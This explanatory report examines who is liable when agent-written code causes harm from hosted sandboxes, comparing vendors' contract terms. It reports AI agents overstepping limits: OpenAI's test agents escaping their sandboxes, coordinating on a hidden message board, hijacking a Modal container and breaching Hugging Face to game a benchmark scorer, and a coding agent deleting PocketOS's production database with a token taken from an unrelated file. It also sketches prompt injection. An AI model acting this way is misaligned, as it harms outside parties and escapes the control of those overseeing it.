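# Who Is Liable When Agent-Written Code Does Harm from a Hosted Sandbox

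## What is a hosted sandbox, and who is involved when an agent's code runs in one?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Those steps often include writing a program and running it immediately. Nobody can be sure what a new program will do, so developers often run it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything around it. Several companies now rent out sandboxes over the internet, which are called hosted sandboxes.

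One company supplies the model, another supplies the sandbox, and a third builds the agent that connects the two and offers it to customers. Someone harmed by the agent's code may never have heard of any of these companies. Contracts, ordinary injury law, computer-crime statutes and the rules on internet intermediaries all affect who must pay, and most of them predate agents. No jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability across the layers of an agent system, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

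### Agents and the places where their code runs

For liability, the most important fact about an agent is that people choose little of its conduct in advance. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The user sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it, changing its method as new information comes in. It can therefore take a step that nobody asked for or expected. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that agents act over long sequences of steps with limited or intermittent human oversight.

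The agent does its practical work in the sandbox. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes it as having its own files, command line and installed software. Hosts use different methods to isolate the program inside from the host machine. Modal, a cloud company, offers two, according to the company's *Networking and security*. One is gVisor, Google software that handles the program's requests to the operating system in place of the host machine's kernel (the operating system's core). The other is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel.

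Hosts in effect rent out computers for short periods. E2B starts a separate small virtual machine for each agent session, bills by the second for processor and memory use, and has started more than a billion sandboxes. Modal had run three billion by October 2026, and Quora uses it to run code that AI models write for users of Poe, Quora's chatbot platform, according to Modal's *Best Sandboxed Environments for AI Code Generation in 2026*. Daytona specialises in sandboxes that an agent can pause and resume. Vercel and Cloudflare sell sandboxes alongside their other web services. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a sandbox as a tool for agents. Code in it can run for up to 15 minutes by default, and customers can extend this to eight hours, according to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*.

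### One job, step by step

The following case is invented. A travel agency asks an operator's agent to collect rival hotels' prices. The model writes a script, which runs in a host's sandbox. The script floods a small hotel chain's booking server with requests for two days, and the chain loses $500,000 in bookings.

The travel agency is the requester, the person or firm that asks the agent to do the work. The operator is the company that builds the agent, connects the model to the sandbox and holds the account with the sandbox host. The model vendor makes and supplies the model that wrote the script, and the sandbox host supplies and isolates the environment in which the script runs. The hotel chain is an outsider, a party that the code harms and that has no contract with any of the other four.

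A job of this kind begins when the requester types an instruction into the operator's product. The operator's software, which developers call the harness, sends the instruction to the model, along with its own standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. In OpenAI's division of the work, the harness handles the cycle of model calls, any human approvals and the audit log, while the sandbox runs commands and reads and writes files.

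The model outputs text and does not run code itself. When a task requires action, the text includes a request to run a command or program, such as a script that visits hotel websites and copies their prices. The harness sends the script to the sandbox, with or without a person reading it first, and the sandbox runs it.

To read a website, the script needs outbound access, the ability to reach other computers over the internet. Modal's sandboxes can connect to any public address unless the customer restricts them. E2B has the same default, according to its *Internet access*, and so does Vercel. Daytona's access depends on the customer's account tier, with full internet access by default on Tiers 3 and 4, according to its *Network limits*. AWS customers choose between limited access and the public internet when they create the tool, according to AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter*.

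Customers of Modal and E2B can block a sandbox's outbound access or limit it to approved addresses, even while the sandbox is running. The list of approved addresses does not limit how often a script connects to them. An agent that collects hotel prices needs the hotels' websites on the list, so the list alone would not stop a script from flooding one of them with requests.

The script's output goes back to the harness, which passes it to the model. The model then either writes more code or reports that the job is done, in which case the requester receives an answer. This cycle can repeat many times for a single request. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, contrasts this process with asking a model to draft an email, where the user reads the draft and decides whether to send it. An agent's causal chain is long and branching, and both the user and the developer may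 be unable to follow it.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

| Party | What it controls | What it can ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (the travel agency) | The request; any data and passwords it hands over; its use of the result | The result, and whatever the operator's product displays of the work |
| Operator | The choice of model and host; the agent's instructions and tools; outbound access; human approvals; stopping the job | The request, the code, the output, and any logs it chooses to keep |
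| Model vendor | The model's training and safeguards; the operator's access to the model | Text going into and out of the model, including the code and the output that comes back |
| Sandbox host | Isolation; default network settings; the operator's account | Account details, computing use and where traffic goes; rarely the request or the content of encrypted traffic |
| Outsider (the hotel chain) | Its own servers and defences | Incoming requests and the internet address they come from, often one belonging to the host or its cloud supplier |

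Contracts and settings shift these positions somewhat, and some vendors take on more of the work. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the vendor runs the harness as well as the model, and customers may supply the sandbox. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that Anthropic queues the session and a program on the customer's side claims it. The customer's program then carries out each action the model requests and posts the result back, so Anthropic receives the inputs and outputs of every action.

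Anthropic sees much less of the sandbox itself. Its *Security model* is a shared-responsibility model, a provider's statement of which security tasks are its own and which are the customer's. Anthropic does not inspect the software that the customer loads into the sandbox, and it leaves the customer to limit outbound access and keep logs.

A host can see which sites a sandbox contacts without seeing what is sent. When Modal enforces a list of approved websites, it reads the site name that a program announces on opening an encrypted connection. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't see the exact page or its content. E2B decrypts traffic only for destinations where the customer has asked it to alter requests, for example to insert a password. A host could therefore notice that one sandbox was repeatedly contacting the same booking server without knowing that a travel agency had asked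 for prices.

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in an AI supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. Developers know their models' failings but not how the models will eventually be used, and users may never learn of those failings. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that model vendors cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has put the model into a particular agent with particular tools. The EU's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, divides the chain into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. Reed and colleagues refer to developers, deployers, users and recipients. Neither scheme has a separate role for the sandbox host, the company that runs the code.

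One company may fill several of the roles. A software firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both operator and requester, and a customer who uses Anthropic's own sandboxes gets the model, the harness and the sandbox from one supplier. In other cases, separate firms fill the roles. The sales-software company Clay runs its agent Sculptor on Anthropic's service and Daytona's sandboxes, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The host may itself depend on another company. E2B runs its standard service on Google Cloud, and it will also run sandboxes inside a customer's own cloud account.

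Someone outside the chain may also steer the agent's work. An agent reads web pages, files and messages as it goes, and a model can mistake text in them for instructions. Security researchers call a deliberate attempt to exploit this weakness prompt injection. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, gives the example of an instruction planted in a source file or log entry that tells an agent to upload private data. If the sandbox has open outbound access, the agent can comply without breaking out of it. According to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, developers should design agent systems on the assumption that such attempts will occur. These attacks complicate liability because the person most to blame may be the hardest to identify.

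### Three kinds of harm

Code in a hosted sandbox can harm the customer's own data. An agent may delete files that the operator or requester gave it to work on, or send confidential documents to a stranger. Modal refers to documented incidents in which coding agents deleted users' files and companies' live databases. In such cases the injured party usually has a contract with someone in the chain.

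Code can also harm the host and its other customers. Many customers' programs run on the same physical machines, and a program that broke through the isolation might read or damage another customer's work. Hosts put much of their engineering effort into preventing this. In E2B's design, a program that defeats the kernel inside its virtual machine must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

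Isolation does little to prevent harm to outsiders. A program with outbound access can flood a server, steal data or break into another company's systems without escaping its sandbox. Tuttle writes for a host with a firewall to promote, but fairly says that isolation alone "contains the process, not its consequences." Examples of such harm include the flooded booking server and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents used a hosted sandbox.

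### The law that applies, and its basic terms

The operator accepts the terms of the model vendor and the sandbox host, and the requester accepts the operator's terms. These contracts largely decide who bears a loss among the parties, but they cannot take away the rights of an outsider, such as a hotel chain, that agreed to none of them. Outsiders rely instead on tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm whether or not they had a contract with the victim, and on statutes such as those against breaking into computers.

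Who bears the loss also affects who takes precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law, under which liability should rest with whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party little reason to try. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead gives the agent the duty to shield users and to clean up harm to third parties. It treats the agent as a wrapper around an outside model and independent tools, and holds the end user ultimately responsible for using the chain at all. An agent has no money, so in practice its duties would have to fall on a company.

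Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured party generally has to show that the other side owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty, and as a result caused the kind of damage that the law compensates.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every sensible precaution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software makers.

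Secondary liability applies to someone who helps or encourages another person's wrong, or profits from it. The claimant ordinarily has to prove that the other person committed a wrong, and most versions of the rule also depend on what the defendant knew or could control.

Joint and several liability lets the injured party collect the whole loss from any one of those liable. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover everything from the driver who has insurance, and that driver then has to pursue the other. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid to recover part or all of the sum from others.

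## What happened when agents used a hosted sandbox to attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet, took over a sandbox on Modal's platform and used it to break into Hugging Face. The sandbox belonged to a Modal customer who had left it open to anyone. The parties do not exactly match those in the hotel example, because nobody asked for the attack and the customer had no known dealings with OpenAI.

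### From a test at OpenAI to a sandbox at Modal

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them without the safeguards in its public products so that it could see their full abilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks did most of the searching for another way to pass.

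OpenAI ran the agents in its own sandboxes, which had no direct internet access and were meant to isolate the agents from one another. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they also used that service to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked from records that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report. They wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

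On 9 July an agent looking for test answers found an application that a customer was running on Modal. The application served CyberGym, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, and ran code that visitors submitted. Agents first ran their own code there at 08:30 UTC, and by that evening they had full control of the customer's container, the isolated unit the application ran in. They found no answers in it, but kept it as a base for sending traffic, running commands and preparing files.

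### The attack and what the agents took

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing system to get access to its internal credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on its servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and had gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters.

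The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, along with credentials for its cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also took a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face said the customer content involved was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some operational records of search queries.

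Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran for about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of them failed. Hugging Face could reconstruct the actions because its staff retrieved logs from the sandbox on Modal while fighting the intrusion. Without those logs, it would have had to rely much more on its own records and on OpenAI's.

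Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model and stated that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

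Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that most of the effort went into working out how the automatic scorer judged answers. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to help them with a test that it had no part in running.

### What each company has said

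Modal says its platform and isolation were "not compromised in any way." By its account, the customer published an endpoint, an address that lets other computers use a program, without requiring authentication. The customer had designed the application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. The agents' code stayed inside that customer's container and affected no other customer. Modal adds that it does not expose sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic by default and that it gives customers controls to lock them down.

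Hugging Face changed its account of Modal's part. *8 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which referred to an external sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". Readers could take that to mean the provider's own sandbox had failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face revised the text on 29 July to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal. The new version attributes the endpoint to a user of the provider. Hugging Face had examined the sandbox's logs and had no evident reason to protect Modal, so its correction is better evidence than Modal's own assurance.

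OpenAI disclosed the Modal episode in stages. Its first announcement mentioned no service other than Hugging Face. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four unnamed services, and that one account had relayed outbound traffic. The August report names Modal and agrees that the endpoint needed no authentication and that the agents did not compromise the underlying platform.

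The accounts differ slightly on how open the customer's application was. Modal describes an application that would run anybody's code, which makes the agents' first step an ordinary use of it. OpenAI's report describes an agent that exploited the application to gain control of the container. OpenAI's list of events also shows that, five hours before the first code ran, agents shared a CyberGym "API key", a kind of password for programs, along with instructions for attacking the application. It is unclear why they would need a key for an endpoint that required no authentication. The legal consequences for both the customer and OpenAI may depend on whether the application was open to anyone or the agents broke into it.

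The customer remains anonymous. Jingxuan He, a Berkeley researcher behind CyberGym, did not know who had set up the application but said they had not secured it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Developers use several versions of CyberGym, so the benchmark's name does not identify the account holder.

### Who could have prevented, noticed or stopped each stage

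The table sets out what each party could do in practice. Whether the law required it to act is a separate question.

| Stage | Who could have prevented it | Who could have noticed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test (8–9 July) | OpenAI, with stronger isolation and safeguards; JFrog, the maker of the package software, if it had known of the flaw | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending the test |
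| Agents take over the application on Modal (9 July) | The customer, by requiring authentication; Modal, by refusing to allow open endpoints | The customer, from its application's activity; OpenAI, from the agents' messages; Modal, from unusual use | The customer, by closing the application; Modal, by suspending it; OpenAI |
| Agents use the sandbox as a base (9–13 July) | The customer, by limiting outbound access | The customer; Modal, from the destinations of the traffic; OpenAI | The customer; Modal; OpenAI |
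| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11–13 July) | Hugging Face, by fixing the flaws in its dataset processing; users who had exposed their credentials, in part | Hugging Face; OpenAI | Hugging Face, which did so; OpenAI |

OpenAI appears in every row, and it had the most warning. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

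OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring system it later deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its preliminary experiments, models given the standing instructions and software from its Codex coding product attacked out-of-scope systems less than one percent as often as models in the test setup. OpenAI produced both figures after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even so, companies seldom volunteer evidence that a precaution they already had might have prevented the harm.

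The customer and Modal had less time to act, about 44 hours between the first agent-run code on Modal and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal credentials. Closing the application in that time would have removed the agents' base before the break-in began. But Modal would have had only weak signs of misuse. The customer had built the application to run strangers' programs, so unfamiliar code in it was normal, and AI developers' programs contact Hugging Face all the time. Modal would ordinarily not have seen what the traffic contained. Modal's statement does not give the date it learned of the misuse.

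By default, Modal blocks unauthenticated visitors but leaves outbound access open. This customer had chosen to let unauthenticated visitors in, and the agents' outbound traffic shows that it had not restricted outbound access tightly enough to stop them. Modal now recommends requiring authentication for anything exposed to the internet and limiting outbound access to the destinations an application needs.

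Closing the sandbox might not have fully protected Hugging Face, because the agents also relayed requests through OpenAI's package service and public web tools. On the evening of 12 July, an agent used the package service to fetch the 731 MB file that another agent had already downloaded through Modal. Late in the attack, though, the agents used a stolen key to join the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, and from there they got past protections around the company's source code. The open endpoint therefore contributed more clearly to the theft of the code than to the first intrusion.

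### Where the incident departs from the usual pattern

No requester asked for the harmful work, even in general terms. In the hotel example, the travel agency wanted prices and the agent collected them badly. OpenAI's staff wanted test scores, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed." The same post quotes one agent writing in its reasoning that an action against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," but the agents carried on. However, people at OpenAI chose to give the models hacking tasks and to remove safeguards for those tasks.

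OpenAI was the model vendor and the operator, and it supplied the sandboxes in which the test began. It made every decision about training, instructions, monitoring and outbound access in the test. In an ordinary case, the vendor would likely blame the operator's instructions and the operator would likely blame the model, but that dispute can't arise here.

At Modal, the usual operator's role was split between OpenAI, which ran the agents, and an unrelated customer, which held the sandbox account. Modal's terms bound that customer, which had sent no agents and was itself a victim of the intrusion. Modal could not enforce those terms against OpenAI for the use of this sandbox, because OpenAI had not rented it.

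OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, which may give Hugging Face contractual arguments against OpenAI that the hotel chain would lack. Hugging Face has no known contract with Modal's customer.

### Claims made so far

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million, though neither demand was a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued on 29 September under California's computer-crime law, naming only OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

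No claim against Modal or its customer had become public by 20 October 2026. Anyone wanting to sue the customer would first have to identify it, and Modal is the company most likely to know who it is. A claim against Modal would have to rest on its decision to let customers publish open endpoints, because all three companies agree that Modal's isolation held.

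## How do the contracts divide the risk among those who signed them?

An operator usually accepts the standard terms of its sandbox host and model vendor when it opens its accounts, and its customers accept the operator's terms in much the same way. Together, these terms leave most of the risk with the operator. The hosts' published lists of security tasks look more balanced, but they are contractually binding only where a contract adopts them.

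### Shared responsibility for security

Amazon's division of security duties is the model for many others. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after security "of" the cloud, from the locks on its buildings to the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer looks after security "in" the cloud, which includes its data, applications and firewall settings. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a plain virtual server must patch the server's operating system. For storage services, AWS does that work, and the customer only has to manage its data and decide who can reach it.

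AWS gives a more specific list of responsibilities for AgentCore, its service for running agents. Under AWS's *Security and access controls*, AWS is responsible for isolating each session, patching the kernel and keeping its own harness code safe. The customer is responsible for the security of the agent's code and of every command the agent runs, for network settings and for preventing prompt injection. AWS checks that a request has the right structure, but does not examine what a prompt means or restrict how the agent behaves. If a customer gives an agent administrator rights over a rented machine, AWS holds the customer responsible for what the agent does there.

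In the hotel example, the flood of requests would fall entirely on the customer's side of this list, because the isolation held and the script was the agent's code. If a script escaped its sandbox and read another customer's files, that would point to a failure on AWS's side. AWS's *Runtime security best practices* assures customers that agent code cannot do this.

The lists allocate work but specify no sum of money or remedy, so a customer needs a promise in the contract to claim compensation. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and the customer accepts responsibility for configuring the services properly. In its *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026), Modal promises to protect customer data in line with its security documentation and warrants that the service will do what the documentation describes.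 If the documentation describes isolation and the isolation fails, Modal has broken its contract. However, the customer's only remedy under the warranty is for Modal to correct the fault promptly.

### What the sandbox hosts' terms provide

The table compares the standard terms of four hosts. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) and Daytona's *Terms of Service* (2025) are the oldest of the four. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

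| Clause | Modal, May 2026 | E2B, 4 December 2024 | Daytona, 1 August 2025 | AWS, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for code | Customer answers for the material it submits and must use the service lawfully | Customer answers for all activity under its account and all it uploads | Customer answers for all activity under its account | Customer answers for all activity under its account, authorised or not, except where AWS's breach caused it |
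| Acceptable use | No harmful code, denial-of-service attacks or direct access for third parties | No malware, unlawful activity or use that would create civil liability | No malware or unlawful activity | No use that breaks the law or AWS's policies |
| Warranty | Service will work as documented; correction is the only remedy | None | None | None |
| Cap on the host's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, or $1,000 if the customer paid nothing | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees for the service that gave rise to the liability |
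| Does the cap also protect the customer? | Yes, even for indemnities | No | No | Yes, but not for indemnities |
| Customer's indemnity to the host | Claims about intellectual property or unlawful customer data | Claims arising from the customer's use, unless E2B's negligence was the only cause | Claims arising from the customer's use | Claims arising from the customer's use or any activity under its account |
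| Host's indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property only | None | None | Intellectual property only |
| Suspension | To enforce the agreement, with notice except in an emergency | At any time, for any reason or none | Immediately, for a security risk or breach | Immediately on notice, for a risk to AWS or others, or a material breach |

E2B, Daytona and AWS hold customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, whether or not a person chose the harmful act. AWS's terms cover even activity the customer never authorised, so an operator cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its agent ignored instructions. Vercel similarly makes customers responsible for whatever an outside tool does once they give it access to their accounts, according to a notice reposted in Host Hunters' *Updates to legal terms*.

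Modal's terms depend instead on what the customer submitted. A script that an operator's own harness sends to Modal very likely counts as submitted by the operator. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents sent the code to an application that an unrelated customer had left open. Modal forbids customers to allow third parties "direct access to or use of the Service". The customer may have broken that rule, although it could argue that visitors were using its application and had no direct access to Modal. That argument is weaker because the application ran whatever code visitors sent.

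If Hugging Face sued Modal over the attack, Modal might struggle to pass the claim on to its customer. The customer promised to cover claims about unlawful "Customer Data", which is material the customer itself provided, but the agents provided the code that did the damage. AWS's indemnity would apply more easily because it covers any activity under the customer's account. AWS customers must also pay for the time AWS's staff and contractors spend answering subpoenas connected with such claims.

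The acceptable-use rules fit deliberate misuse better than accidents. Modal prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic, but the travel agency's script flooded the hotel chain's server by mistake, and a court might not call that an attack. E2B's ban on uses that "would give rise to civil liability" would apply whenever the operator was liable to the hotel chain, even if the harm was accidental. E2B also bars customers from developing third-party applications that interact with its services without its written consent. Read literally, that rule covers most of the agent products E2B is meant to support.

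All four hosts reserve the right to suspend an account, but none of these clauses obliges the host to do so. An operator whose agent has run out of control for two days therefore has no obvious claim under the contract that its host should have stopped the agent sooner.

### What the model vendors and coding tools provide

OpenAI sets out its position in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement for businesses and in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* give customers ownership of the model's outputs. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates that text to 17 June 2025 and summarises its main clauses in *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, publishes its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), dated 15 January.

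| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic, as summarised by ConductAtlas | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the output | Customer alone answers for its use and must check its accuracy | Customer owns the output and answers for claims connected with its use of the service | Customer must judge whether the output is suitable, with human review where appropriate |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property | Intellectual property only |
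| Customer's indemnity | Claims about the customer's application, its content or use that breaks the agreement | Claims connected with the customer's use, such as its inputs or policy violations | Claims based on the customer's negligence, unauthorised use or combination of the service with unapproved products |
| Cap | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees for either side, with no listed exception |

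The hosts, model vendors and coding tools in the two tables indemnify customers only for intellectual property, if at all. If an agent's code deletes a database or breaks into a server, the company whose model wrote it does not indemnify the operator. These terms appear to be typical of the industry. The secondary summary stateofai.pages.dev credits TermScout and Stanford's CodeX with a March 2025 finding that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability.

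Even the intellectual-property cover may fail when an operator connects several companies' products. OpenAI does not cover outputs that the customer used "in combination with products or services" from someone else, and running the code in another company's sandbox is arguably such a combination. Modal, AWS and Cognition also have exclusions for combinations. If an operator is accused of infringing copyright because its agent reproduced a competitor's code, each supplier could blame the combination with the others' products.

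OpenAI also has a clause specifically for agents. It makes users of its "dots", which are autonomous agents, and related features responsible for the actions the agents take "on their behalf". Users must also provide oversight appropriate to the task and its possible consequences. ConductAtlas dates these responsibilities to 30 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a customer's agent did something similar while working on an ordinary task, the clause would not settle who was responsible. OpenAI could argue that the customer had failed to supervise the agent, and the customer could argue that a break-in they never asked for was not done on their behalf.

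An operator that builds its own agent through OpenAI's API has less room to dispute responsibility. The Services Agreement makes the operator responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by people who use its application.

Loyal Agents, a project that compared model vendors' consumer terms in 2026, points out that an agent provider can promise its customers limited duties even if its model vendor has promised none. Runtime, which supplies agents to payment and finance teams, instead puts responsibility on the customer. When one of its agents moves money or changes records through a system that the customer connected, Runtime's *Terms of Service* (4 October 2026) treat the customer as having acted. The customer must indemnify Runtime against resulting claims, while Runtime caps its own liability at the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees.

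### The hotel chain's claim, followed through the contracts

Suppose the operator in the hotel example rents its sandbox on E2B's terms, buys its model from OpenAI and supplies the travel agency on terms like Runtime's. The hotel chain has lost $500,000 and can choose whom to sue. Tort law determines whether it would win against any of them, but the contracts determine who bears the loss after that.

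If the hotel chain recovered from E2B, E2B would seek indemnity from the operator because the claim arose from the operator's use of the service. If it recovered from OpenAI, OpenAI would do the same because the claim concerned the operator's application. If the hotel chain recovered from the operator, the operator would have no indemnity from either supplier. It could turn to the travel agency, but the agency's promise to cover agents' actions applies only to systems it connected, and it never connected the hotel chain's public website. The operator would have to rely on the agency's broader promise to pay for the agency's own violations of law or of other people's rights.

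The agency would be in no better position if the hotel chain recovered damages from it first. The agency bought the agent "as is" and could recover no more from the operator than the larger of $100 and a year's fees.

No company in this chain promises that the code will be safe to run. The model vendor leaves the customer to evaluate the output, the host provides a place to run the code, and the operator warns the requester that agents make mistakes. A requester that wants such a promise has to negotiate for one.

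The host and the model vendor usually have no contract with each other either. If model-written code damaged the host's machines, the host's contractual claim would be against the operator, even if a flaw in the model caused the damage. If the operator had no money, the host would bear the loss unless tort law gave it a direct claim against the vendor. This gap can remain even if the operator buys everything through one cloud company. Anthropic itself sells its models on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, so a customer that runs them beside an AgentCore sandbox has one contract with Anthropic and another with AWS.

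The contracts also send disputes to different places. Modal requires its customers to sue in California. E2B sends most disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, Daytona to one in Delaware and Cognition to one in New York. OpenAI also requires arbitration. An operator with claims against both its host and its model vendor may have to bring them separately, and it could lose both if the tribunal hearing the claim against the host blamed the model and the other tribunal blamed the sandbox.

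### What a cap of twelve months' fees is worth

Suppose the host was at fault and the operator has paid the hotel chain $500,000. The operator has paid the host $2,000 a month for the past year, so a cap of twelve months' fees limits its recovery to $24,000 and leaves it $476,000 short. To recover the full amount under such a cap, the operator would have had to pay the host about $41,700 a month.

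An operator can easily recover less. One that opened its account three months before the accident has paid only $6,000, so it can recover at most that amount. AWS counts only the fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. If $300 of the $2,000 monthly bill went on sandboxes and the rest on storage, the cap over a full year would be $3,600. If the model vendor was also at fault, an operator that had paid it $5,000 a month could recover up to $60,000 from it, which with the host's $24,000 would still cover less than 17 percent of the loss.

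The operator would also have to show that the contract lets it recover this kind of loss. All the hosts in the table exclude indirect or consequential losses, which follow from a breach only because of the customer's particular circumstances. A host would argue that a payment to a hotel chain is that kind of loss. The operator would reply that the payment is the direct cost of the failure. If the host won this argument, the operator would receive nothing, whatever the cap.

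The caps protect the operator much less when the host claims against it. Suppose the hotel chain sued the host and won $500,000, and the host then relied on the operator's indemnity. Daytona's cap protects only Daytona, so the operator would owe the full amount. AWS's cap excludes payments under the indemnity, so the operator would owe the full amount plus AWS's legal fees. Modal's general cap also covers indemnities, so the operator would owe Modal no more than $24,000, and perhaps nothing if the indemnity did not cover the claim. The choice of host could therefore change what the operator owes about twentyfold, although the sandboxes might be technically interchangeable.

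### The PocketOS deletion

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. The agent belonged to the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it met a credential problem and decided to fix it itself. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, and the backups were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and neither the agent nor the cloud provider asked anyone to confirm it.

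Everyone directly involved had a contract with someone else in the chain. ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption* quotes a clause in Cursor's terms about its feature for running code without review. A user who turns the feature on assumes all the risks of running the code, including data loss. ConductAtlas first recorded the clause on 30 April, within days of the deletion, so it was probably already in force when the deletion happened. If PocketOS had turned the feature on, the clause would put the loss on PocketOS. If Cursor's agent had run commands without permission to skip review, the clause would not apply and PocketOS would have a stronger claim.

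PocketOS would have had difficulty holding Anthropic liable. If it used the model through Cursor, it may have had no contract with Anthropic. According to ConductAtlas, a business that does have a contract with Anthropic cannot recover the value of lost data.

PocketOS's claim against the cloud provider would depend on the provider's terms, which Brinsa does not describe. Terms like those of AWS would leave PocketOS with little recourse. AWS customers are responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it, they must make their own backups, and they can't recover the value of their content. A provider that sold its service "as is" made no promise to require a second step before one token could erase a database and its backups, though PocketOS could reasonably criticise the design for lacking one.

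The car rental businesses would seek compensation from PocketOS. Under standard terms, the small company in the middle therefore bears the loss, except for whatever its own terms exclude. Brinsa does not report who paid.

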